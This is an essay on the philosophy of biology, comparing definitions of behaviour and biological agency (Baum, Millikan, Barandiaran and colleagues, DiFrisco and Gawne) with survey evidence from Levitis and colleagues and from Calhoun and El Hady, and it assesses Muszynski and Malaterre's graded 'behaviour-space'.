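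If behaviour requires functions that come from natural selection, two identical creatures can differ in whether they behave. Philosophers often imagine lightning accidentally assembling an exact copy of a living person. The copy walks and talks, but natural selection has never acted on it, so its movements have no functions and strictly speaking are not behaviour. Ludwig's person who has existed for only five minutes raises the same problem for Dretske. Millikan accepts the consequence and argues that a theory of functions should not be judged by such imaginary cases. This defence is reasonable for a biologist, who will never meet such a creature, but the view still implies that watching an organism, or even dissecting it, cannot by itself establish that it behaves.

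### Baum's four principles

The behaviour analyst William Baum also relies on evolution, but he includes the effects of learning. In *What Counts as Behavior?*, Baum (2013) says a final definition is impossible because any definition would change as knowledge grows, so he offers four principles instead.

Baum's first claim is that only whole living organisms behave. Part of his argument comes from the philosophers Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, who say that it is senseless, not merely false, to say that a brain thinks. Baum extends this to all behaviour, so that it is also senseless to say that a brain or an inanimate thing behaves. This part of the argument is weak, because engineers seem to understand one another when they talk about how a machine behaves. His evolutionary argument is better. Organisms exist largely because interacting with their surroundings helped their ancestors to reproduce,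 and it is whole organisms that find food, escape predators and mate.

Baum's second principle is that behaviour is purposive, meaning that its consequences shape it over a lifetime or over many generations. Flipping a light switch to see and flipping it to warn a prowler are different activities because they have different consequences, even though the finger moves in the same way. Purpose in this sense requires no intention. Some caterpillars develop different camouflage depending on what they eat, and Baum considers this as purposive as a person avoiding a food that once made him ill. He doubts that trying to separate development from behaviour is worthwhile here, whereas Levitis and colleagues always try to separate them.

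Third, behaviour takes time. A photograph of a man with an open book does not show whether he is reading, pretending to read or daydreaming. We would have to watch him for a while, and might become more confident if he later told us what was interesting about the book. A photograph of a rat with its paw on a lever is just as ambiguous, because the rat may have stepped on it by accident while exploring. This is partly a point about evidence, but Baum also thinks that behaviour is interaction with the environment, which cannot happen in an instant.

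The last principle is that behaviour is choice. An organism could always be doing something else, and over a long enough period it does. If a pigeon spends more time pecking at one key, it has less time for another key or for preening. Baum calls this division of time among activities the animal's choice, so choosing need not involve a moment of decision. He adds that a living organism is always behaving, with sleep and coma as marginal cases. On his view, the guard dog that does not bark is still behaving, because lying quietly is one way a dog can spend its time.

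Baum admits that it can be hard to match behaviour to its consequences. If pressing a lever sometimes brings a rat food and sometimes water, it may be unclear which presses are for food. Even if the rat makes long presses when water is plentiful and short ones when food is, he thinks it would be circular to conclude from this alone that the rat is doing two different things. Identifying the torpedo's goal raised the same problem, which a history of consequences reduces but does not remove.

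Baum's most surprising claim is that behaviour has no agent. When a rat presses a lever, he says, strictly "the rat did nothing". Lever pressing occurred, and we assign it to the rat, which is only the medium in which it happened, as water may be the medium of a chemical reaction. If he is right, we could settle what behaviour is without settling what an agent is. But he then needs another way to explain why the spider's walking belongs to the spider more closely than the beetle's drifting belongs to the beetle. He can say that consequences have shaped the walking and not the drifting, though the difference then lies in history rather than in anything the spider is doing now.

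### Norms from self-maintenance

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde try to find the purpose in the organism's present organisation. They set three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual whose own processes mark it off from its surroundings. It must be more active than its environment in regulating the exchanges between them. And it must regulate them according to a norm that comes from the agent itself, so that its activity can succeed or fail.

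A bacterium swimming towards sugar shows how the conditions work together. The cell continually rebuilds its membrane and internal machinery from what it takes in, which keeps it distinct from the surrounding water. It changes how it swims as the sugar concentration changes, and this affects how much sugar it meets. If it gets too little, the processes that make it a cell will stop. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, and swimming away from it would usually be a mistake.

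A candle flame meets only some of these requirements. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it helps to maintain itself, but it does nothing to find more wax when the supply runs low. The thermostat regulates the temperature very well, but a person chose the setting, and the thermostat's survival doesn't depend on the room staying warm. The torpedo destroys itself when it hits its target.

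This answers Taylor's question about whose purpose it is, since the norm belongs to the thing whose existence depends on it. But many animals do things that harm their own survival. In *Antechinus*, small marsupials, the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. If the norm is to stay alive, the males are failing when they mate, which seems wrong. Natural selection easily explains the mating, because it favours traits that lead to more offspring. Supporters of the self-maintenance account can add other norms, such as those of self-sustaining habits or social groups, but then a norm no longer has to come from what keeps the individual alive.

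In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares this kind of account with one based on a system's dynamics. He requires any scientific account of agency to show where agency fits among causes and that at least one explanation needs it. Critics of biological agency mostly deny that anyone has met the second requirement.

### Does "biological agency" explain anything?

Some biologists and philosophers make large claims for agency. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that there is no life without it. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021) hope that studying how organisms respond to their circumstances will fill gaps in evolutionary theory, such as the origin of complex new traits.

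James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025) reject this programme in *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They mainly criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that this claim adds nothing testable to what biologists already know about mechanisms that work at several levels at once.

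Their first argument is about goals. If a goal is any state a system reliably reaches from different starting points and after disturbances, then death is a goal of every animal, and staying near the ground is a goal of everything with mass. Biologists could rule out such goals by asking what natural selection favoured, but then the explanation comes from selection rather than from the goal. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing also doesn't predict when healing will fail, whereas studying the signals between cells might.

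DiFrisco and Gawne also question whether a whole organism can be the cause of what it does. A small group of brain cells largely controls daily rhythms in mammals, even though these rhythms look like something the whole animal does. To test whether a whole yeast cell, rather than some part of it, causes a change, a biologist would have to alter the whole without altering any part, which is impossible. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that causes can run from the whole to the parts. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell opens and closes channels in its membrane, and the channels in turn change the voltage. But this is an ordinary mechanism, and explaining it doesn't require calling the voltage an agent. Their argument does not refute Baum's first principle, because one can attribute an activity to a whole organism and still look for its causes in the parts.

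DiFrisco and Gawne argue similarly about choice. The bacterium *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available. Some biologists call this a decision, but DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell has more than one stable state and that a known set of genes moves it between them. Some purely physical systems also have several stable states, such as a layer of fluid that forms regular patterns of flow when heated from below. If switching is enough for agency, they argue, it is hard to see why the fluid isn't an agent.

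DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency is a psychological concept, useful for describing humans and perhaps other animals with complex nervous systems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's concern that extending it to all life suggests a hidden self-awareness. He and Gawne are less critical of the self-maintenance account, saying that such work describes real features of cells but could do so without the word "agency".

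In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball says that DiFrisco and Gawne's critique confuses a phenomenon with a theory about it. He agrees that some supporters of agency have made the claims they attack, but says that others, including himself, have not. He thinks agency arises from mechanisms and evolution, and is something for biologists to explain. He compares it to photosynthesis, which nobody thinks is unreal just because we can describe the absorption of light and the movement of electrons separately.

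Ball also argues that natural selection explains less than his opponents suppose. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular fox gave up or a particular hare turned left. To explain those, we need to know how the animals weigh hunger, distance, tiredness and danger. He thinks a theory of agency could describe what such cases have in common across foxes, hares and much simpler organisms.

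DiFrisco and Gawne seem right about the stronger claim. Saying that an organism does something because it is an agent explains very little unless one can say what would be different if it were not. This objection doesn't refute Ball's weaker claim. He compares agency with photosynthesis, but biologists can measure whether a leaf is photosynthesising, for instance by the oxygen it gives off, and they have no agreed way to measure agency. Ball says only that it is conceivable that someone will find one.

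Talk of goals might still be useful before then. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, observe that goal-based explanations can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. But these advantages are for the person explaining, and would not show that the organism has anything extra.

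### Where machines stand

Whether a thermostat or a torpedo can behave depends partly on the facts about it and partly on whether the definition mentions organisms.

| Account | What it requires | Does the definition exclude artefacts? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | For behaviour, any outward change; for purposeful behaviour, also a goal and the object's own energy | No. The torpedo has a purpose, and so does the heating system |
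| Millikan | An outward change in an organism, with a biological function | Yes, though artefacts can have functions of other kinds |
| Baum | Activity of a whole living organism, shaped by its consequences | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | An individual that regulates its exchange with its surroundings by norms from its own upkeep | No, but the thermostat and the torpedo fail the test |

DiFrisco and Gawne note that researchers in artificial intelligence often call any system an agent if it senses its surroundings and responds to them, which includes thermostats and chatbots. That usage is close to the cybernetic one and conflicts with Baum's. On the self-maintenance account, whether a machine is an agent is more of an empirical question. A machine that found its own energy, rebuilt its worn parts and would fall apart if it stopped doing so could be an agent on that account, but Baum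 would still say that it makes no sense to speak of its behaviour.

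## What biologists say when they are asked

Philosophers sometimes defend or attack a theory of behaviour by citing what biologists think. Pollon, for example, objects that Burge's claim that plants do not behave contradicts the view of biologists. Two surveys can be used to check such claims. In the earlier one, biologists did not agree on whether a plant bending towards the light counts as behaviour.

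In *When ‘What Animals Do’ Doesn’t Seem to Cover It*, Angier (2009) describes how that survey began. Daniel Levitis was a teaching assistant on an animal behaviour course at Berkeley, and on the first day the professor told the class that behaviour is "what animals do". When he asked her for the full definition, she referred him to the textbook, *Animal Behavior*. It didn't define the term, and neither did any other reference work he consulted.

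### The definitions in print

Levitis and colleagues searched textbooks, dictionaries and journals. They found more than 25 definitions that differed in what qualified as behaviour, and over 100 sources that gave no definition but, in their view, should have. They chose eight of the definitions to represent the range.

- Niko Tinbergen (1955): "the total movements made by the intact animal".
- Beck and colleagues (1991): an animal's externally visible activity, in which coordinated activity of the senses, nerves and muscles responds to changing conditions.
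- Starr and Taggart (1992): a response to stimuli that draws together sensory, neural, hormonal and other components. They add that behaviour has a genetic basis and that experience can often modify it.
- Wallace and colleagues (1991): an organism's observable activity, including anything it does that involves action or a response to stimulation.
- Raven and Johnson (1989): the way an organism responds to stimulation.
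- Davis (1966): what an animal does. The same book has a section on plants, so Levitis and colleagues treat "what an animal or plant does" as a separate definition.
- Grier and Burk (1992): an animal's measurable muscular and secretory responses, or in some cases their absence, along with related changes such as those in blood flow and skin colour.

Levitis and colleagues applied all eight definitions to the same 20 phenomena. The spider's web was the only one that every definition included. By their reading, five definitions also include both the beetle in the current and the frog's journey round the Sun. Grier and Burk's definition excludes both, but it includes a cat's production of insulin, because that is a secretory response. The published definitions therefore disagree even about cases that nearly all biologists find easy.

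### The survey of three societies

For their survey, Levitis and colleagues wrote 13 general statements, such as "Behavior always involves movement", and chose most of the 20 phenomena to challenge at least one of them. Geese flying in a V formation challenge the statement that only individuals behave, and a sponge pumping water challenges the statement that behaviour always uses muscles, since sponges have none. The spider's web challenged none of the statements and served as a control.

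After trying out an earlier version of the survey on 63 undergraduates, the researchers invited members of three scientific societies to answer online. They kept 174 responses: 97 from the Animal Behavior Society, 63 from the International Society for Applied Ethology and 14 from the Society for Plant Neurobiology. Most respondents (124) described themselves as professionals in behavioural biology.

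Respondents first answered yes, no or "unsure" to whether each phenomenon was behaviour. They then judged the general statements the same way. Levitis and colleagues calculated approval ratings by averaging the answers, counting yes as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and no as 0. The last column of the table shows what counts as behaviour under the definition they proposed afterwards.

| Phenomenon | Approval rating | Behaviour by the definition of Levitis and colleagues? |
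|---|---|---|
| Geese fly in a V formation | 99% | Yes |
| A spider builds a web | 97% | Yes |
| Zebra herds break up to breed and re-form afterwards | 96% | Yes |
| A person decides to do nothing tomorrow if it rains | 81% | No |
| Algae swim towards nutrients | 78% | Yes |
| A dog salivates before feeding time | 75% | Yes |
| A sponge pumps water to gather food | 74% | Yes |
| A rat dislikes salty food | 66% | No |
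| Ants that could lay eggs do not, because they are not queens | 64% | Yes |
| A chameleon changes colour in sunlight | 57% | Yes |
| A plant bends its leaves towards light | 48% | Yes |
| A plant's stomata (breathing pores) close to save water | 38% | No |
| A heart beats harder after a nightmare | 34% | Unclear |
| A person sweats in hot air | 24% | No |
| A cat produces insulin | 14% | No |
| A rabbit grows thicker fur in winter | 13% | No |
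| A mouse floats in zero gravity | 11% | No |
| A frog orbits the Sun with the Earth | 10% | No |
| A horse becomes arthritic | 6% | No |
| A strong current sweeps a beetle away | 5% | No |

No phenomenon received a unanimous answer. Every self-described professional in the two animal societies, the main group of experts, accepted the spider's web as behaviour, but some other respondents doubted it.

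An approval rating reflects unsure answers as well as agreement, so it can be higher than the share of people who said yes. Only 7% of respondents agreed that people can all tell what is behaviour just by looking, but that statement has a rating of 14% because others were unsure. The plant's 48% could come from an even split between firm opinions, from widespread uncertainty, or from a mixture. It doesn't mean that the plant is half behaving, although Muszynski and Malaterre argue on other grounds that behaviour comes in degrees.

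Levitis and colleagues counted a rating of 64% or more as strong approval and one of 24% or less as strong disapproval. These limits are 20 points above and below 44%, the average for all the questions, so they depend on which questions the survey included. A few more easy cases like the spider would have raised them. Levitis and colleagues also didn't apply the limits strictly, since they list the rat's dislike of salt as disputed despite its 66% rating.

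Of the general statements, respondents agreed most often that behaviour is always a response to a stimulus, whether internal or external (87%). Most also agreed that an individual's internal processes always influence its behaviour (78%), that whole individuals behave rather than their parts (70%), and that a developmental change is usually not behaviour (69%). Few agreed that behaviour always involves movement (8%) or that human behaviour is always under conscious control (10%), and 36% agreed that only animals behave.

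### How respondents contradicted themselves

Levitis and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever someone accepted a phenomenon as behaviour and also accepted a general statement that ruled it out. By this measure, 52% of respondents contradicted themselves, and 26% did so more than once. The self-described professionals did no better than the rest, at 51%.

Twenty-four people agreed with the statement that behaviour always happens through muscular activity. A sponge has no muscles, so by this rule its pumping cannot be behaviour, but 18 of the 24 (75%) said that it was. The proportion in the whole sample was almost the same, so accepting the rule seems to have made no difference to how people judged the sponge. Similarly, 23 people agreed that only animals behave but also said that the swimming algae were behaving, although algae are not animals.

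Some apparent contradictions may have simpler explanations. A respondent may have forgotten that sponges lack muscles. Others may have thought that only individuals behave, but accepted the V formation as behaviour because each goose adjusts its own flight. Levitis and colleagues object that a single goose cannot produce a V, but a respondent could reply that the V is only the result of what each goose does. Since 31% said only individuals behave and nearly everyone accepted the V formation, this pair of answers could account for much of the 52%.

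Levitis and colleagues left some apparent contradictions out of their count because they might have come from careless reading. For example, a respondent who says that behaviour is always a response should not count the rat's dislike of salt as behaviour, because a dislike is only a disposition to respond. Including such cases would have raised the share of respondents who contradicted themselves to close to 90%.

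They conclude that both experts and novices recognise behaviour by intuition rather than by applying a definition. The muscle example supports this well, since people judged the sponge much as they would have without the rule. One professor of behavioural biology reported knowing behaviour by sight, sound, smell, touch or electrical sensing.

### The definition of Levitis and colleagues

Levitis and colleagues used the answers to write their own four-part definition. Roughly, behaviour is a coordinated response by a whole living organism, or a group of them, to something inside or outside it, unless the response is easier to understand as development.

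- "Internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions)": the organism must coordinate the response itself, so the beetle's drifting does not qualify. An inaction can qualify, like the guard dog's silence.
- "Of whole living organisms (individuals or groups)": this excludes the work of a single organ. "Whole" means that several systems of the organism take part, so an animal that has lost a leg still behaves. Groups can behave too, which covers the geese, duet singing and a game of chess. "Living" excludes machines, although no question in the survey was about machines.
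- "To internal and/or external stimuli": hunger can prompt a search for food just as the smell of food can.
- "Excluding responses more easily understood as developmental changes": this excludes the rabbit's winter coat.

The definition does not require a nervous system. For plants, sponges and single cells, Levitis and colleagues suggest looking for another mechanism that coordinates the organism quickly. Angier reports that oak trees releasing their acorns together over great distances would count as behaving.

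Levitis and colleagues say that their definition formalises what biologists already mean, but it departs from the survey answers in both directions. The largest departure is the decision to do nothing tomorrow if it rains, which 81% of respondents counted as behaviour but which the definition excludes as information processing without a response. The definition includes the plant that bends its leaves, which only 48% counted. Levitis and colleagues can defend this inclusion by citing the respondents' general views, since most thought that behaviour is a response to a stimulus and does not require muscles. Respondents who held those views but denied that the plant behaves would need a further reason that is not in the definition.

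The requirement that the whole organism respond is harder to apply. Levitis and colleagues count the bending of leaves as behaviour but not the closing of stomata, apparently because they attribute the bending to the plant itself and the closing to parts of it. It isn't obvious why, since a leaf is also a part. They also count the dog's salivation but not the person's sweating, though glands produce both. Their reason might be that the dog has to recognise the signs of feeding time, which takes more than its salivary glands, but the brain helps to control sweating too.

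Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016), in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, point out that under a strict division between behaviour and physiology, Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs learned to drool at a signal, would not count as studies of behaviour. Levitis and colleagues avoid this result, but only by counting salivation as behaviour more readily than sweating.

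### The fourteen plant specialists

Members of the three societies gave quite different answers about plants. Members of the Society for Plant Neurobiology rated the bending leaves at 79%, professionals in the Animal Behavior Society at 49%, and those in the International Society for Applied Ethology at 35%. The ratings for the stomata, in the same order, were 71%, 37% and 28%. The plant group rated the statement that only animals behave at 14%, while the professional applied ethologists rated it at 54%.

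The plant group had only 14 people, so one person changing from no to yes would raise its rating by seven points. Only two of them called themselves professionals in behavioural biology, and seven said they had little specialised knowledge of it. They may not be typical plant scientists either. Plants have no neurons, so a society for plant neurobiology probably attracts people who already think plants and animals have more in common than most biologists suppose.

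The group's small size also affects the overall results, because all 174 respondents count equally. If each society had counted equally instead, the rating for the bending leaves would have been about 55%, which is still no consensus but is slightly above the middle instead of slightly below. Cvrčková and colleagues point out more generally that animal biologists bias the overall result because they are the majority.

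They also object that only two of the phenomena involved plants, and neither was a case of growth. Plants move mainly by growing, as when a root grows round an obstacle. Respondents were never asked whether such growth was behaviour. Cvrčková and colleagues, who propose a definition better suited to plants, think some of it is.

It is awkward for them that the plant group also agreed, with a rating of 79%, that a developmental change is usually not behaviour. They suggest that plant biologists may not regard growth as a "change", because plants grow all the time. That is possible, but the respondents may simply think that growth is usually not behaviour.

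Pollon's remark about Burge is therefore only partly right. Burge's view conflicts with the answers of this small group of plant biologists, but biologists who study animals are divided about plants, and many of them would agree with him.

### A survey across disciplines

Calhoun and El Hady (2023), in *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*, surveyed a much wider range of academics, from neuroscientists and ecologists to engineers and philosophers. They analysed 455 completed questionnaires, about 42% of those started. Participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to questions about general principles and particular cases.

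The researchers recruited participants through Twitter, mailing lists and colleagues. *Can you define behavior?*, a message to a mailing list for computational neuroscientists, offered participants the chance to win a $50 gift card. Because participants volunteered, we cannot use the results to estimate what proportion of all academics, or of all neuroscientists, hold a given view.

On 43 of the 48 questions, fewer than 80% of participants gave the same answer. They largely agreed that a dog following a scent trail is behaving and that behaviour need not be intentional. They disagreed most over questions such as whether computer programs can behave and whether behaviour always involves interaction with the environment. They also split almost equally among yes, no and maybe on whether reaching for a tree in virtual reality is the same behaviour as reaching for a real one.

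The figure of 43 out of 48 partly reflects how Calhoun and El Hady chose their questions. They looked for topics they expected to be controversial, tested the questions on experts in animal behaviour, and made sure that no question got the same answer from every expert. Levitis and colleagues also chose borderline cases. A questionnaire made up of clear cases, such as spiders and drifting beetles, would have found far more agreement, so neither survey can show how often biologists disagree in their ordinary work.

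Calhoun and El Hady sorted both the questions and the participants using hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar items and then joins those groups into larger ones. The six groups of questions concerned reflexes, actions, the need to understand an animal's mind, movement, things other than animals, and cognition. Calhoun and El Hady named the seven groups of participants according to their answers.

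| Group | Especially common among |
|---|---|
| Broad: accepts most things as behaviour | Undergraduates; people who study fish, birds and other non-mammalian vertebrates |
| Motor outputs of animals | Professors |
| Broad, but mostly motor | Ecologists; people who study invertebrates; molecular neuroscientists |
| Cognition | People who study humans |
| Broad, but only for animals | Ecologists; systems and computational neuroscientists |
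| Well-defined or well-understood animal behaviours | People who study humans; cognitive neuroscientists |
| Animals acting with intentions | People in the humanities; undergraduates |

These groups differed sharply over whether reflexes count as behaviour. Overall, 67% of the answers were "yes", but the figure was 94% in the broad group, 25% in the group that emphasised intentions and 19% in the cognition group. The last two groups firmly denied that the knee-jerk was behaviour. The cognition group was less certain about a baby urinating, perhaps because its members thought the baby might have some motive.

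Some of the differences are to be expected, since someone who studies how a worm with a few hundred neurons moves towards a chemical has little reason to make behaviour depend on intentions, while a philosopher who studies human action has more. Other differences are harder to explain. Molecular neuroscientists answered more like cognitive neuroscientists than like those who study neural circuits, which surprised Calhoun and El Hady. Answers also shifted steadily with seniority. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they change their minds as their careers advance or whether each generation learned to use the word differently.

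The number of groups is partly a matter of choice. Calhoun and El Hady say that they could have divided the participants at other points, and that more questions or participants might have revealed further groups. They had expected to find behaviourists, who would explain behaviour without mental states, and cognitivists, who would treat mental processes as central to it. Very few participants clearly belonged to either camp, but this result depends on one author's judgement about which questions each would answer yes to.

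### Consistent and contradictory at once

Calhoun and El Hady say that individuals have consistent definitions of behaviour, and they contrast this with the contradictions that Levitis and colleagues found. But the two surveys tested for different things.

Levitis and colleagues checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another, while Calhoun and El Hady tested whether some of a person's answers help to predict the others. They trained a statistical model on part of the sample, then used it to predict the remaining participants' answers to half of the questions from their answers to the other half. The model was right 63% of the time on average, better than chance.

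A person's answers can be predictable and still contradict each other. Suppose most people who say behaviour requires muscles also say that sponges, which have no muscles, behave. A model could learn this pattern and predict both answers correctly. Calhoun and El Hady did not count logical contradictions, so their result does not show that their participants avoided them.

The 63% accuracy shows that people do not answer at random. Someone who accepts one reflex as behaviour is likely to accept others, which suggests some underlying idea of what behaviour is. That idea need not be a definition, and "consistent" seems too strong a word for it when more than a third of the predictions were wrong. Calhoun and El Hady also leave open how participants understood the questions. Someone who says that a computer behaves may mean only that it is sometimes useful to describe its output as behaviour.

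### What usage can settle

The surveys are good evidence of how biologists and other academics use the word "behaviour". Respondents agree about the spider and the beetle but disagree about many cases in between, partly according to what they study. Calhoun and El Hady conclude that researchers do not need a single definition but should say which one they are using. Their example is fertilisation. Biologists long described it as something the sperm does to the egg, until they found that the egg takes an active part. In Calhoun and El Hady's view, an unstated assumption about what was behaving had kept biologists from noticing the egg's role.

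Deriving a criterion for behaviour from such evidence is much harder. Nearly everyone denies that the drifting beetle is behaving, but this doesn't favour any one theory, because Dretske, Frankfurt, Burge and Millikan could all agree, each for a different reason. The disputed cases would distinguish their theories, but respondents disagree about those cases. They also contradict themselves, so anyone who builds a definition from their answers has to decide which answers to reject. Levitis and colleagues rejected the popular answer about the person who decides to do nothing, and they needed an argument to justify that.

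A large majority might still be mistaken. Cvrčková and colleagues recall that many prominent scholars denied that plants reproduce sexually until the early nineteenth century, long after botanists first described it. One reason was that sex seemed to require movement. In a 1750 survey, most naturalists might well have denied that plants reproduce sexually, but their answers would not have been evidence about how plants reproduce.

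The comparison works only if there is also a fact about whether plants behave. If the line between behaviour and other events depends on how we explain them, usage may have more authority, because differences between disciplines could reflect the different explanations they need. One could test this by describing the same bending plant to two groups of biologists, explaining the mechanism to only one group, and comparing their answers, but neither survey did so.

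## Behaviour as a matter of degree: the role of mechanism and explanatory detail

A yes-or-no definition of behaviour must either include or exclude a plant's bending, even though biologists disagree about whether it counts. Levitis and colleagues want a definition to be both "operational", naming characteristics anyone can use to decide what qualifies, and "essential", including what we think should qualify and excluding what we think should not. These requirements are hard to combine in a case like this. If people's intuitions about the plant conflict, any clear answer will go against many of them.

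Muszynski and Malaterre propose that behaviour is a "spectrum concept", meaning that something can be behaviour to a greater or lesser degree. They think the trouble comes from assuming that every phenomenon either is or isn't behaviour. Many everyday concepts come in degrees. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, but no particular height divides them, and we don't conclude that "tall" needs a better definition. If behaviour is similar, the spider's web and the beetle's drifting are still clear cases at opposite ends, and there may be no further fact about whether the plant "really" behaves.

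Muszynski and Malaterre argue that three characteristics of a phenomenon drive biologists' intuitions about whether it is behaviour: the complexity of the mechanism behind it, the stability of the mechanism's constituent entities, and the quantity and significance of the mechanism's inputs. All three come from biologists' mechanistic explanation of the phenomenon. They form the axes of a three-dimensional "behaviour-space", whereas tallness depends only on height. One could accept that behaviour comes in degrees but think these are the wrong axes.

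### The three axes

A mechanism is more complex, roughly, if it has more parts, more kinds of part or more interactions between them. Building an orb web takes a complex mechanism. The spider stretches a thread across a gap, adds a frame and spokes, lays a temporary spiral to walk on, and then replaces it with a sticky one, judging the spacing with its legs. If the spider falls off a table, its weight explains the fall, and we need to describe hardly any mechanism.

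The constituent entities are the parts that make up the mechanism. A spider has the same legs, nerve cells and silk glands when it finishes a web as when it began. A root grows round a stone by adding and lengthening cells, so some of its parts are new by the time it gets past. If stable parts make a phenomenon more like behaviour, much of development falls towards the low end of this axis. Levitis and colleagues exclude development altogether, while Cvrčková and colleagues count some plant growth as behaviour. A graded axis would allow a compromise in which the root's growth is behaviour, but less so than an animal's walk round the same stone.

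The knee-jerk has one main input, the tap, whereas the web-building spider responds to the places where it can fix a thread, the tension of the threads and the part of the web it has already built. An input's "significance" could mean how much it changes the outcome or how much it matters to the organism. These readings give opposite results for the drifting beetle, because the current determines nearly all of its path but the beetle does not use the current as information. The second reading fits better with the common view that the beetle is not behaving.

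Muszynski and Malaterre use the space to compare what people mean by behaviour in humans, other animals and plants. They argue that these seemingly separate concepts all draw on a single, malleable one. In *A roadmap to explanatory pluralism*, Muszynski and Malaterre (2020) ask whether biologists have several unconnected concepts of behaviour or whether the different concepts are "gradations" within a more unified class. If they are gradations, a botanist and a psychologist who disagree about a plant share an idea of behaviour but apply it to different amounts of the space.

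If there were only one scale, people might draw the line at different points, but anyone who counted the plant's bending as behaviour would also count everything higher up the scale. The strictest person's list of behaviours would therefore fit inside everyone else's. The groups that Calhoun and El Hady found do not fit this pattern, because one emphasised cognition and another the motor output of animals, and neither emphasis is just a stricter version of the other. Three axes can accommodate such groups, since one person may care most about complexity and another about inputs. But if everyone may draw a boundary of any shape, the three-axis space can fit almost any pattern of answers and so predicts very little.

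### Five cases in behaviour-space

The table places five phenomena from the survey of three societies along the axes. The placements are rough estimates from textbook biology, not Muszynski and Malaterre's own, and one could reasonably move several. The last column gives the survey's approval ratings.

| Phenomenon | Complexity of the mechanism | Stability of its parts | Inputs | Approval rating |
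|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider builds a web | High | High | Many | 97% |
| Algae swim towards nutrients | Moderate | High | Few | 78% |
| A plant bends its leaves towards light | Moderate | Low or high, depending on how it bends | Few, mainly light | 48% |
| A cat produces insulin | High | High | Several, mainly blood sugar | 14% |
| A current sweeps a beetle away | Very low | High | One, the current | 5% |

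The web and the beetle are easy cases. The beetle's body is as stable as the spider's, so stability alone can't make something behaviour, but the beetle ranks lowest on the other two axes. The algae also fit reasonably well. Each cell has to detect nutrients and adjust the beating of its appendages, which takes a simpler mechanism than the spider's but a much more complex one than the beetle needs to drift.

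The plant has no single place on the scale of behaviour because plants bend in different ways. A seedling on a windowsill bends by growing faster on its shaded side, which permanently changes its cells. A bean plant can also tilt its leaves at small joints, where cells swell and shrink as water moves in and out, and the same cells can later tilt the leaf back. The joints have more stable parts than the growing stem, so the bean leaf is probably the better example of behaviour on Muszynski and Malaterre's account. The survey mentioned neither mechanism, so some of the disagreement about the plant could have come from respondents imagining different plants.

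The hard case is a cat releasing insulin when its blood sugar rises. Glucose enters certain cells of the pancreas, which break it down for energy. This closes potassium channels in the cell membrane, which changes the voltage across the membrane and lets calcium flow in. The calcium makes packets of stored insulin merge with the membrane and empty into the blood. Gut hormones increase the release, and nerves can start it before any sugar has arrived. The mechanism is intricate, with lasting parts and several inputs, yet its approval rating as behaviour is only 14%.

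Changing the weights of the axes does not help. Suppose we score a phenomenon as (*c*, *s*, *i*), for complexity, stability and inputs, and combine the three numbers into one degree of behaviour, *B*(*c*, *s*, *i*). If each feature makes a phenomenon more like behaviour, *B* must increase whenever one number increases and the others stay the same. So if insulin production scores at least as high as the bending plant on every axis, and higher on at least one, its degree of behaviour is higher too, whatever weights we choose. In the table, it does score at least as high on every axis. The survey ratings don't measure degree, but they differ by 34 points in the opposite direction, which is hard to dismiss.

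A defender could dispute the placements. A plant responds to the direction and colour of light, and to gravity, touch and the time of day. *Decision Making in Plants* argues that plants, like bacteria, choose between movements by integrating information, though more slowly and mostly through growth. If that gives the plant a higher score for inputs than the pancreas, weighting inputs heavily could rank the two correctly. But the pancreas also integrates information, from the blood, the gut and the nerves, so it is far from clear that the plant should score higher.

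Respondents may also not have had the whole mechanism in mind. In the survey, the cat produces insulin "because of excess sugar in her blood", a description that gives one cause and one effect and makes the process sound simple. If that is why respondents didn't count insulin production as behaviour, their answers depended on how complex an explanation they were thinking of, and hormone specialists should be more willing than other biologists to call it behaviour. This seems unlikely, though nobody appears to have checked.

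A simpler explanation is that the pancreas is only part of the cat. Most respondents agreed that whole individuals behave, rather than their organs, and Levitis and colleagues exclude insulin production for this reason. A swimming alga has a simpler mechanism than a pancreas, but the whole organism swims. Muszynski and Malaterre could add a fourth axis for how much of the organism takes part. It could be graded like the others, since a sneeze involves more of the body than sweating does. They present their three characteristics as the major ones, which leaves room for more. But the new axis would then provide most of the explanation for the insulin case, and it concerns what responds more than how complicated the response is.

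Insulin production is therefore evidence that the three axes do not fully account for biologists' intuitions, but behaviour could still come in degrees.

### What makes an explanation deeper

Levitis and colleagues offer a yes-or-no definition, but it depends on explanation almost as much as behaviour-space does, because it excludes whatever is easiest to explain as development or as the work of cells, tissues or organs. This test needs some interpretation when applied to the algae. An alga is a single cell, so processes in a cell explain everything it does, and a literal reading would exclude its swimming. Levitis and colleagues count the swimming as behaviour, presumably because the cell is the whole organism.

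People often call an explanation deeper when it gives more detail. "The plant bends towards the window because light comes from there" is shallow by this standard. A deeper explanation describes which pigments absorb the light, how the growth hormone auxin moves to the shaded side of the stem, and how the cells there lengthen.

Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, measure an explanation's depth by the range of changes it can cover. On their account, an explanation relies on a generalisation about how one thing depends on another. We test the generalisation by intervening, which means changing the supposed cause without disturbing anything else that could affect the result. If the generalisation still holds, it is invariant under that intervention. In the simplest comparison, one generalisation is deeper than another if it is invariant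 under all the same interventions and some others.

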